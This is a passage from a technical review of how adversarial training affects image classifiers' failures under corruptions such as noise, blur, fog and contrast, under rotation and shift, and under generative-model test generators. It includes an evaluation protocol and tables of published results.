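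Results within a batch can also look more precise than they are when many tests come from the same seed. Suppose a network gets 60% of 1,000 old failing tests right. If each test came from a different seed, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If the tests came from only 50 seeds, and all versions of a seed tended to pass or fail together, the margin would be closer to 14 points. Resampling whole seeds instead of single images gives an interval that accounts for this dependence.

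Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, shows how consistently one set of results exceeds another but little about how large the difference is. Ishimoto and colleagues report its maximum value, 1.00, for both the repair rates and the break rates when comparing their method with Arachne. The repair rates averaged 74.7% for their method and 17.1% for Arachne, a gap of 57.6 percentage points. The break rates averaged 1.5% and 0.2%, a gap of 1.3 points. The difference in percentage points is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a network.

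### A minimal protocol

The procedure below assumes that people have already checked which old failing tests are valid. You et al. recommend using separate data to repair a network, choose its final version and test it, and seeds can be divided the same way.

1. **Divide the seeds before generating new tests.** Use one group for any retraining on generated images, another for choosing the radius and the final weights, and a third only for the last test. Keep every version of a seed in the same group.
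2. **Decide what would count as success.** For example, require the fresh failure rate to fall by at least a third compared with the control, with a loss of no more than 2 points of clean accuracy.
3. **Train two controls.** Give one the same starting weights, number of epochs and learning rates as the adversarially trained network, but only ordinary images. Train the other on images with simple random changes of the kind that caused the failures, such as small rotations.
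4. **Repeat each kind of training at least five times**, with different random seeds for the training itself, and keep all the results.
5. **Confirm that adversarial training worked on its own terms.** Test it with AutoAttack on unused images. If accuracy under attack has barely risen, a poor repair rate says little about what adversarial training could do.
6. **Rerun the old tests.** Report the repair rate and the break rate with the number of images behind each, separately for rotations, brightness and every other type of change.
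7. **Run the generator again on the original network, the controls and the adversarially trained networks.** Use the same unused seeds and the same number of generated images, repeat the search several times, and have people check a random sample of the failures from each network.
8. **Report differences from the controls in percentage points**, with intervals that allow for shared seeds and for variation between training runs.

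If there isn't enough time for all of this, I would keep the ordinary-training control and the fresh tests from unused seeds.

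## What to expect for noise, blur, brightness, contrast and rotation

Adversarial training helps with some of the changes that a coverage-guided generator makes and hurts with others, so how well a repair works depends a good deal on the mix of changes in the batch of failures. Much of the evidence comes from corruption benchmarks, which apply fixed effects to ordinary test images. CIFAR-10-C, the usual benchmark for small photographs, has 15 main effects, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. It covers all four of DeepHunter's changes to pixel values but not rotation, translation, scaling or shearing. Its images were not selected for being failures, so the results are accuracies, not repair rates.

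### Coarse and fine changes

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky that gradually pales towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, while fur or a wire fence has a high one. Any image, and any change to an image, is a sum of coarse and fine patterns like these.

Two changes of equal size can affect a network very differently. Brightening a row of eight pixels might add 0.1 to each of them, which is as coarse as a change can be. A very fine change would add 0.1 to the first pixel, subtract 0.1 from the second, and keep alternating. Both changes have the same $\ell_\infty$ and Euclidean distances. But if a network's first layer averages each pixel with its neighbour, the alternating pattern cancels out, while the brightening passes through in full.

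Reducing the contrast pulls every pixel towards the mean brightness $m$:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m), \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the dark half of the row rises from 0.2 to 0.35 and the bright half falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The change is $+0.15$ across one half and $-0.15$ across the other, so it is coarse, like the row itself. Photographs also consist mostly of coarse patterns, so changing their contrast mainly affects low frequencies, as does adding fog. Random noise contains much more fine detail than a photograph does. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) explains that blur also affects high frequencies, because it weakens edges and other fine features.

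### Gains on noise, losses on fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues compared two large convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10-C, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. These are most of their results, as percentage accuracy averaged over the five levels of severity.

| Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference |
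|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | +9.4 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | +2.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 |
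| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 |

Average accuracy rises, but accuracy falls on seven of the 15 corruptions. Another common summary, the mean corruption error, divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios, so a score above 100% means that the network is worse. The adversarially trained network scored 108%. Its error rate on fog rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7, which outweighs the large improvement on glass blur, where the ratio is 0.46. A paper can therefore report the same network as better or worse than the original, depending on the summary it uses.

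The loss on brightness is close to the loss on unaltered images, so it probably reflects a general drop in accuracy. The same could be true of contrast in this table. The loss on fog is almost twice the loss on unaltered images and needs another explanation.

Yin and colleagues also quote a much larger loss on contrast from an earlier study by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. The ordinary network in the earlier study did better at the worst severity than the ordinary network in the table did on average over all five, even though the most severe change should be the hardest. The networks or the test images must have differed, so the 30-point drop is evidence that adversarial training hurts accuracy on contrast changes, but a poor guide to how much.

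### Why coarse changes get worse

Yin and colleagues propose that training on PGD's images makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, because the changes PGD makes when attacking an ordinary network contain more fine detail than photographs do. Noise and many kinds of blur then affect the trained network less, but anything that disturbs coarse patterns affects it more.

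One experiment added wave patterns of equal Euclidean size, one at a time, to 1,000 test images and measured the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. In another test, which used random noise restricted to a narrow band of low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

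A more direct test used an ordinarily trained network, without adversarial training, and filtered fine detail out of every image before the network processed it. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Forcing a network to use coarse patterns was therefore enough to produce the same kind of trade-off.

Saikia and colleagues got a similar effect with another method, penalising rapid variation in the output of a network's first layer, which discourages the network from using fine detail. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting network did better on all the high-frequency corruptions and worse on brightness, contrast and fog.

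But frequency doesn't explain everything, because training on coarse, low-frequency noise doesn't always protect against coarse corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but can't ignore coarse patterns, because photographs consist mostly of them.

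Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, checked the account with a different measurement. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, as FGSM does, and split it into frequencies. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. Consistent with this, removing all but the coarsest, low-frequency patterns from CIFAR-10 images reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.9% to 18.6%, but an adversarially trained network's only from 81.6% to 67.5%.

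The ordinary SVHN network was already most sensitive to low frequencies, unlike the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training reduces reliance on fine detail, so it may help less on house numbers, where that reliance was already lower. This might partly explain why Yan and colleagues' SVHN networks lost more accuracy on DeepHunter's images than their CIFAR-10 networks did.

Adversarial training severely reduced accuracy on some corruptions of larger photographs. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested it on 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at the second of five severity levels. Accuracy fell from 44.6% to 13.7% on images with fog and from 40.9% to 18.5% on images with altered contrast, but only from 84.6% to 81.8% on unaltered images. It also fell on all four kinds of blur, by 0.8 to 4.4 points, so the gains on blurred CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to larger ones.

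In the same study, a network that relied on coarse patterns did not get worse on fog or contrast, which is hard to reconcile with the frequency account. The researchers trained it without adversarial examples, using a penalty on sensitivity to medium and high frequencies. It improved on all four kinds of blur, as expected, but also improved slightly on fog, to 46.7%, and on contrast, to 46.6%.

A simpler explanation for part of those losses may be that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore faint edges. PGD can brighten the dark side of an edge and darken the bright side, so with a radius of 8/255 it can erase any edge with a step of up to 16/255, or about 0.063. Faint edges therefore become unreliable during training. Reducing the contrast to a fifth turns a clear edge of 0.3 into a faint one of 0.06, which the network would then ignore. Fog also makes edges fainter. This would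 explain why the frequency penalty did no harm, since it never taught the network to ignore faint edges. It also fits the results for networks trained on random noise, which hides faint edges too. In the study by Yin and colleagues, noise training lowered accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 57.0%. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, but if it is right, the loss should grow with the training radius.

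### A smaller radius

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, make the best case for adversarial training as a repair for corruptions. Earlier researchers had often concluded that it didn't help, but they had tested published networks trained at radii chosen to resist attacks. Kireev's team trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Average accuracy on the 15 corruptions was 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255. Training at 1/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.1% to 93.3%.

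Adversarial training helped more with stronger corruptions, raising accuracy from 87.6% to 90.8% at the lowest severity and from 57.9% to 71.2% at the highest. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy on corrupted images more closely. The training took little compute because FGSM is adequate at such a small radius.

This result is surprising at first because the corruptions change images by far more than the training radius. When training limited the Euclidean distance, the best radius was 0.1, and the corruptions were typically about ten times as large. The min-max argument gives no guarantee at that distance, but it concerns the worst possible change, and corruptions are not chosen to fool the network. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the nearest errors further away also pushes away errors in other directions, which protects against larger changes that are not chosen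 to cause errors.

They also explain why adversarial training can do better than adding random noise. In an image with thousands of pixels, random noise of a given strength almost always has nearly the same total size. A network can therefore learn to handle noise of exactly that size, and the researchers found that its loss was higher on both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training covers every change up to the radius and didn't have this problem. Mixing unaltered images into the noise training largely solved the problem and raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, slightly better than adversarial training. However, the comparison favors noise training because noise is one of the effects in the benchmark.

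The average doesn't show that accuracy drops substantially on some corruptions. The next table gives accuracy on individual corruptions for networks that Kireev's team trained with a limit on Euclidean distance.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
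| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast and fog at every radius, and the loss grows steadily with the radius, as the explanation based on faint edges predicts. At the radius with the best average, accuracy falls by 12.9 points on contrast and 11.0 on fog, but by only 1.5 on unaltered images. Kireev and colleagues report these losses, but they also write that adversarial training helps with each broad type of corruption. In their figures, however, average accuracy on snow, frost, fog and brightness falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%.

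The first four rows correspond roughly to DeepHunter's four changes to pixel values. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy would rise from 75.2% to 81.5% at a radius of 0.1. The whole gain comes from noise. Without it, average accuracy would fall from 84.5% to 80.9%, and a batch of failures caused mainly by contrast would probably look worse after the repair. These averages are only a rough guide, because DeepHunter's changes differ in strength from the benchmark's, but they show how much the result for a mixed batch depends on which changes it contains.

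The gains also nearly vanished on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with an $\ell_\infty$ limit and to 48.4% with a Euclidean one, even after a search for the best radius. Another form of adversarial training, based on a network's measure of how different two images are, reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C but only 48.8% on the ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10-C, it lost slightly more accuracy on contrast and fog than training with the Euclidean limit did.

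Two points weaken the CIFAR-10 result a little. The team chose the radius using the same corruptions as in the final test, although four other corruptions led to the same choice in most cases. More seriously, Ghamizi and colleagues found that additional ordinary training gave almost the same gain on corrupted images as adversarial training, although they used a radius of 8/255 rather than 1/255.

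More recent methods have improved the average somewhat. In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang and colleagues train three copies of a network, one on unaltered images and two on adversarial examples with different distance limits, and regularly merge their weights. With a ResNet-18, plain adversarial training reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10-C and the merged network reached 77.8%. On CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 41.4% and 49.1%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so we can't tell from it whether either method beats ordinary training.

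The team describes the CIFAR-10-C figures as accuracy at the highest severity, but 75.2% is close to the 73.8% that Kireev's team found at the same radius across all severities. If the new figures are also averages over all severities, the merged network does worse on corrupted images than simple training at 1/255. It is still the better choice for someone who also needs protection against attacks, since it classified 43% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. The published results are averages over all corruptions, so they can't show whether the method avoids the losses on fog and contrast.

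### Brightness and contrast combined with an attack

Changing an image's contrast or brightness can remove the protection that adversarial training gave a network without reducing the network's accuracy. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) multiplied every pixel by a number slightly below 1 and, in some tests, added a small constant. Pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so this lowered the contrast and turned the black background of MNIST's digits grey. They then attacked a PGD-trained network from Mądry's group, using both the original and the rescaled digits.

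Rescaling alone barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%, compared with 98.2% on the original digits. But attacks with a radius of 0.3 succeeded on up to 99.95% of the rescaled digits, compared with 9.7% of the originals.

Part of this increase is unsurprising, because a pixel change of 0.3 does more damage to a low-contrast image, where it covers more of the gap between the stroke and the background. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results with the radius reduced in proportion to the contrast, which is the fairer test.

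| Contrast | Constant added | Accuracy without attack | Attack success, radius 0.3 | Attack success, reduced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 0 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

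With the reduced radius, lowering the contrast to 90% alone has only a small effect. Also adding 0.05 to every pixel raises the attack success rate from 15.2% to 82.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a similar change raises it from 6.4% to 56.0% with the reduced radius, again with no loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "blind spots", areas with few training images. They support this with a separate finding that attacks succeed more often on test images further from the training set. But the rescaled digits were hardly further from the training set than the originals by the same measure, so distance doesn't explain the sudden collapse very well. A plausible cause is that the background in MNIST is almost perfectly black, so a network can resist attacks by ignoring every pixel below a certain brightness. A grey background brings those pixels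 closer to the cut-off, so a small attack can push them over it.

The result is less alarming for someone repairing ordinary failures than the paper's title suggests, because a small change in brightness or contrast didn't make the network misclassify digits. It matters more for systems that might be attacked, because resistance measured on standard test images may disappear under slightly different lighting. Tests of such systems should therefore also run the attack on brightened and low-contrast images.

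### Rotation and translation

The min-max argument gives no reason to expect protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* by rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. In one test they chose the rotation and shift at random. In another they tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The random test is closer to a single DeepHunter change.

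| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |

On MNIST, PGD training made the network clearly worse, mostly on shifted images. It lowered accuracy under the worst shift alone from 89.8% to 34.1%, but hardly changed accuracy under the worst rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised worst-case accuracy by 3 points, too little to count as a repair, and lowered random-case accuracy by about as much. When random rotations and random shifts were applied separately, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points, about the same as on unaltered images.

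Yan and colleagues' MNIST networks did slightly better on DeepHunter's images after weak PGD training. Better PGD training might have made them do worse on these images, because the MNIST network in the newer table came from a training setup known to resist PGD well and handled shifts much worse than an ordinary network.

Training on random rotations and shifts worked far better. An improved version applies ten random combinations of the two to each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2% but made training about six times slower. On ImageNet, random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, but the improved version reached 52.8%.

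Random search was better than gradient search at finding rotations and shifts that fool a network. Engstrom and colleagues wrote the rotation and shift as differentiable operations and used PGD to adjust the angle and distance. After 200 gradient steps, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had 62.7% accuracy. Ten random tries reduced it to 20.1%, and trying all the combinations reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle changes, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. A differentiable change can therefore still be a poor fit for gradient-based training, which may help to explain why Yang and colleagues found no advantage for DeepHunter's differentiable changes.

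*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) tests networks trained on a dataset from earlier work, in which images were altered to keep mainly the features that a PGD-trained network relies on. These networks gained some resistance to pixel attacks, but under every spatial attack in the study they were much less accurate than networks trained on the original images. Features that survive small pixel changes don't seem to be especially useful for recognising a rotated or shifted object.

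### Can one network handle both?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), trained networks on several datasets with PGD pixel attacks at increasing radii and recorded how often a random rotation or shift changed the prediction. Larger radii made these changes more frequent. Training on larger rotations also made networks more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

Their CIFAR-10 results for VGG-16 quantify the trade-off. These experiments rotated images randomly by up to 180 degrees in either direction.

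| Training | Unaltered | PGD attack at 8/255 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| PGD on randomly rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| PGD, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Gradual training on both, after rotation training | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

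PGD training changed accuracy on rotated images by only 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. Training on rotated images raised that accuracy by about 50 points. So a network that fails on rotated images needs to be trained on them, and PGD training can't replace this.

The two rows in which one kind of training followed the other show again that a second repair can undo the first. An engineer who fine-tunes an attack-resistant network on rotated images could end up with no resistance to attacks. Kamath and colleagues got a better compromise by increasing the rotation range and the attack radius together in stages, but the resulting network was still 26 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network. That loss is hard to justify unless the system must handle images at any angle.

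They also prove that some trade is unavoidable in a simplified setting. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones whose order a rotation changes. If a classifier's accuracy on rotated inputs is at least $1-\eta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 99% accuracy on rotated inputs, the limit is 89%. Every network in the table has far lower accuracy under attack, so the theorem can't explain the size of the trade-off on real photographs, and the experiments are better evidence.

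Other attempts to combine the two kinds of robustness have had partial success. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between pixel and spatial changes during training was important for a good balance, but its best method fell short of specialised networks in all but one setting. For rotation and translation alone, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) added a training penalty that encourages the same output for an image and its altered version. This reduced worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 by a fifth, which would turn an error rate of 30% into 24%, without extra computing time.

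### Expected effects by type of change

The table shows what to expect from training with PGD or FGSM on small pixel changes, compared with ordinary training. None of these experiments measured scaling or shearing, so that row is inferred only from the size of the pixel changes they cause.

| Change | Expected effect of adversarial training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Large gain on small photographs, even at a small radius | Strong for CIFAR-10, weak for larger photographs |
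| Blur | Gain on glass and Gaussian blur, little change on motion and defocus blur; small losses on larger photographs | Moderate, because results differ between datasets |
| Brightness | Loss about as large as on unaltered images | Fairly strong, with similar results in three studies |
| Reduced contrast | Loss, which grows with the training radius | Strong for the direction, but the size ranges from 5 to 30 points |
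| Fog | Large loss, which also grows with the radius | Strong, on both small and larger photographs |
| Rotation | No useful repair | Strong for CIFAR-10, moderate for digits |
| Translation | No useful repair on photographs, and serious harm on digits | Moderate, mainly from one study |
| Scaling and shearing | Probably no useful repair | Weak, with no direct measurements |
| Slight change in brightness or contrast, followed by an attack | Accuracy holds without the attack, but most of the protection can disappear | Strong for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, untested on photographs |

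## Failures found with generative models

Some failures come from changes that no preset operation can make. A network may call a palace a castle when the sky behind it turns cloudy, or misclassify a dog when it moves to the other side of a lawn. Test generators can produce such changes with an image generator, a neural network trained to make pictures like those in a dataset. PGD training doesn't cover these changes, and limited evidence suggests that this training can make failures of shape and layout easier to find.

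### Changing the code instead of the pixels

An image generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. In the notation of *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), a pixel attack turns an image $x$ into $x + \delta$, while an attack on the code produces $G(z + \lambda)$. Both attacks can limit the size of the change they add, but a small change to the code may cause a very large change in the pixels.

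A simple generator might draw one white bar on a row of black pixels, with the bar's position as its only code. Raising the code by 1 moves the bar one pixel to the right, so one pixel goes from white to black and its neighbour from black to white. A pixel attack with a radius of 8/255 could not make these changes. But the generator could not add faint noise to the background, because it can only draw bars.

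A search can still follow gradients here. Suppose that raising the code darkens pixel 2 at a rate of 1 and brightens pixel 3 at the same rate, and that the loss has a gradient of 0.2 for pixel 2 and 0.5 for pixel 3. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.3,$$

so moving the bar to the right raises the loss. A background pixel might have a gradient of 5, and it would make no difference, because the code can't change that pixel. PGD on the pixels would change it straight away.

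### The method of Dunn and colleagues

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, use BigGAN, which can generate images of any chosen class from ImageNet's 1,000. The early layers of its 18 mostly determine high-level features such as an object's shape and position, and the late ones mostly determine edges, materials and colours. Dunn's team changes the outputs of the first six layers as well as BigGAN's input code.

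1. Choose a label $y$ and a random code, and let BigGAN draw the image. This is the seed. Discard it if the network under test doesn't label it $y$.
2. Choose a wrong label $t$ for the network to be tricked into giving.
3. Add an adjustment $p_i$ to the output of each early layer, so that layer $i$ passes on $g_i(h_{i-1}) + p_i$ instead of $g_i(h_{i-1})$. All the adjustments start at zero.
4. Draw the image again, run the network on it, and compute the loss
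$$L(p) = \max_{k \neq t} f_k(x) - f_t(x) + c,$$
where $f_k(x)$ is the network's confidence in label $k$ and $c$ is a chosen margin.
5. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the adjustments, by working backwards through the network under test to the pixels and then through BigGAN to its early layers. Move the adjustments a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the loss is negative, which means that the network prefers $t$ to every other label by more than $c$. The image is now a failing test with the label $y$.

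A test takes about 0.8 minutes to make. Its label can be trusted only if the adjustments stay small. To keep them small, the method relies on starting from zero and moving slowly.

This method uses gradients, so the failures it finds don't belong to the set $F$ defined in the background section, but they are still informative. If adversarial training doesn't repair them, the reason must be the kind of change, because the method searches with gradients just as PGD does.

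To check that the method finds real faults, Dunn's team gave each of eight networks a false rule. One network was trained on images of buildings labelled "palace" under a clear sky and "castle" under a cloudy one, whatever the building was. When the method altered images to change this network's answer from "palace" to "castle", the sky became visibly cloudier in 67% of the tests. In the opposite direction, the sky cleared in 73%. Another network learned to tell oranges from lemons by the presence of leaves. The tests revealed this rule 69% of the time in one direction but only 11% in the other. The researchers suspect that BigGAN is bad at drawing lemons with leaves. An image generator can only expose a failure if it can draw the images that trigger it, so finding few failures doesn't prove that a network is sound.

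PGD training is poorly suited to removing false rules of this kind. A photograph of a palace under a clear sky still shows a clear sky after PGD alters it, so the rule keeps giving the right answer throughout training. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about background colour.

### The transfer test

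In the 2021 paper, Dunn's team tested two ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. One was trained using PGD with a Euclidean radius of 3, and the other was the FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues, with a radius of 4/255. The team made failing tests for two ordinary networks, EfficientNet-B4 and a standard ResNet-50, then ran the adversarially trained networks on those tests. Some tests had pixel changes, and others had feature changes made with BigGAN. The table gives the percentage of tests that each adversarially trained network classified correctly.

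| Tests made for | Adversarially trained network | Pixel changes | Feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | PGD | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | FGSM | 53% | 24% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | PGD | 36% | 25% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | FGSM | 32% | 22% |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different kinds of fault, because the same treatment fixes one kind much better than the other. Consistent with this, every feature test changed the pixels by far more than the usual limits for pixel attacks.

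The test did not measure the two adversarially trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, but the 2020 paper reports it as 57.9% for the PGD-trained network and 55.5% for the other. Both networks therefore did about as well on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet as they do on ordinary photographs, but less than half as well on the feature tests. The comparison is rough because the seeds were images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, which were probably easier than average. Running the two networks on the unaltered seeds would have provided a direct baseline.

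Wrong labels explain part of the gap. In the team's earlier experiments, people agreed that about 80% of the altered images still showed the original class. If that holds here, the PGD-trained network's 27% would be at most 34% of the valid feature tests, still far below 56%. For tests made for the standard ResNet-50, the same correction raises 25% to at most 31%, compared with 36% for pixel changes. That 5-point gap is weak evidence of a different kind of fault, so the main evidence comes from the EfficientNet tests.

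Some seeds in the transfer test may also not have clearly shown the intended class. In the 2020 experiments, a majority of five judges rejected an average of 53 of every 192 unaltered BigGAN images for this reason. Those experiments excluded the rejected images, but the transfer test seems not to have screened its seeds. If the pixel tests started from the same kind of seed, the unclear images would have lowered the figures in both columns.

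A more serious gap is the lack of an ordinary network as a control. An ordinary ResNet-50 might also have got 27% of EfficientNet's feature tests right, or even more, in which case the figure would not be evidence that adversarial training helped.

### New tests against the adversarially trained networks

Transferred tests show only whether old failures persist. The 2020 study made new tests for each network, including the same two adversarially trained ones. It gradually relaxed a limit on the total size of the adjustments to BigGAN's neurons until the tested network gave the chosen wrong label, so a larger size means the network is harder to fool. The size is the Euclidean length of the adjustments, each measured relative to its neuron's normal variation. These are the average sizes for changes to different parts of BigGAN.

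| Network | Clean accuracy | First 6 layers | Middle 6 | Last 6 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, FGSM | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 networks 14 to 19 times harder to fool with fine changes, such as texture, and about five times harder to fool with medium ones. But it made them easier to fool with coarse changes of shape and layout, which needed to be only about a third as large as before. These coarse changes are made in the generator's early layers, where the 2021 method also makes its tests. An engineer who had found failures with that method could therefore find that a quarter of them pass after adversarial training, but that new ones are easier to produce.

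Dunn and colleagues offer much the same explanation as Yin and colleagues did for the losses on fog: a network that ignores fine detail depends more on coarse features, and so on any false rules it has learned about them. This effect may occur only with detailed images. On MNIST's digits, adversarial training didn't affect how easily coarse changes fooled the network, but it still helped against fine ones.

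EfficientNet-B4 had no adversarial training, yet it matched the adversarially trained networks on medium changes and on changes to all layers at once, and it was about three times harder to fool with coarse changes. The adversarially trained networks had a clear advantage only on fine changes. EfficientNet-B4's clean accuracy was also 27 points higher than the PGD-trained network's. Because it differs from the adversarially trained networks in both architecture and training, we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

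The figures have a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. A search of all 18 layers can make every change that a search of the middle six can, so the smallest change that fools the network can't be larger for all layers than for the middle six. Yet for the PGD-trained network, the smallest change found averages 36 for all layers and 21 for the middle six. The search of all layers evidently missed smaller changes, so the figures are only upper limits on the smallest change that fools the network.

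Gradient searches don't work equally well on all networks. Adversarial training usually makes the loss vary more smoothly, so its gradient guides a search better. Perhaps the search came closer to the smallest coarse change on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary one. I doubt this explains a threefold difference, especially as it didn't prevent a large difference in the opposite direction for fine changes. But only a different kind of search could rule it out.

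### Searching without gradients

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new images. For MNIST, each code has 400 numbers. The simplest version of the search adds a random amount to one number, decodes the result and scores the image. It keeps the change if the score improves, then moves on to the next number. A genetic version keeps a population of codes and combines the best ones. Both versions need only a score based on how the network under test responds, not a gradient.

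Kang and colleagues also ran the simple search on raw pixels. It reached the same score, but the image looked like static, while the search over codes produced something like a digit. A failing test needs a correct answer, though, and an image that looks like a digit may not have one. One of SINVAD's aims is to find images between two classes, which even people are unsure how to label. Such an image can show where a network's class boundaries are, but there is no correct answer for a repair to restore.

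Later tools have more control over what changes. *Mimicry*, the tool of Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, uses StyleGAN, whose intermediate code has a separate part for each layer. In the version they describe, the first three parts control shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the rest mostly colour. Mimicry blends the seed's code $w_0$ with the code $w_g$ of an image from the class that the network considers second most likely:

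$$w' = \kappa\, w_0 + (1-\kappa)\, w_g.$$

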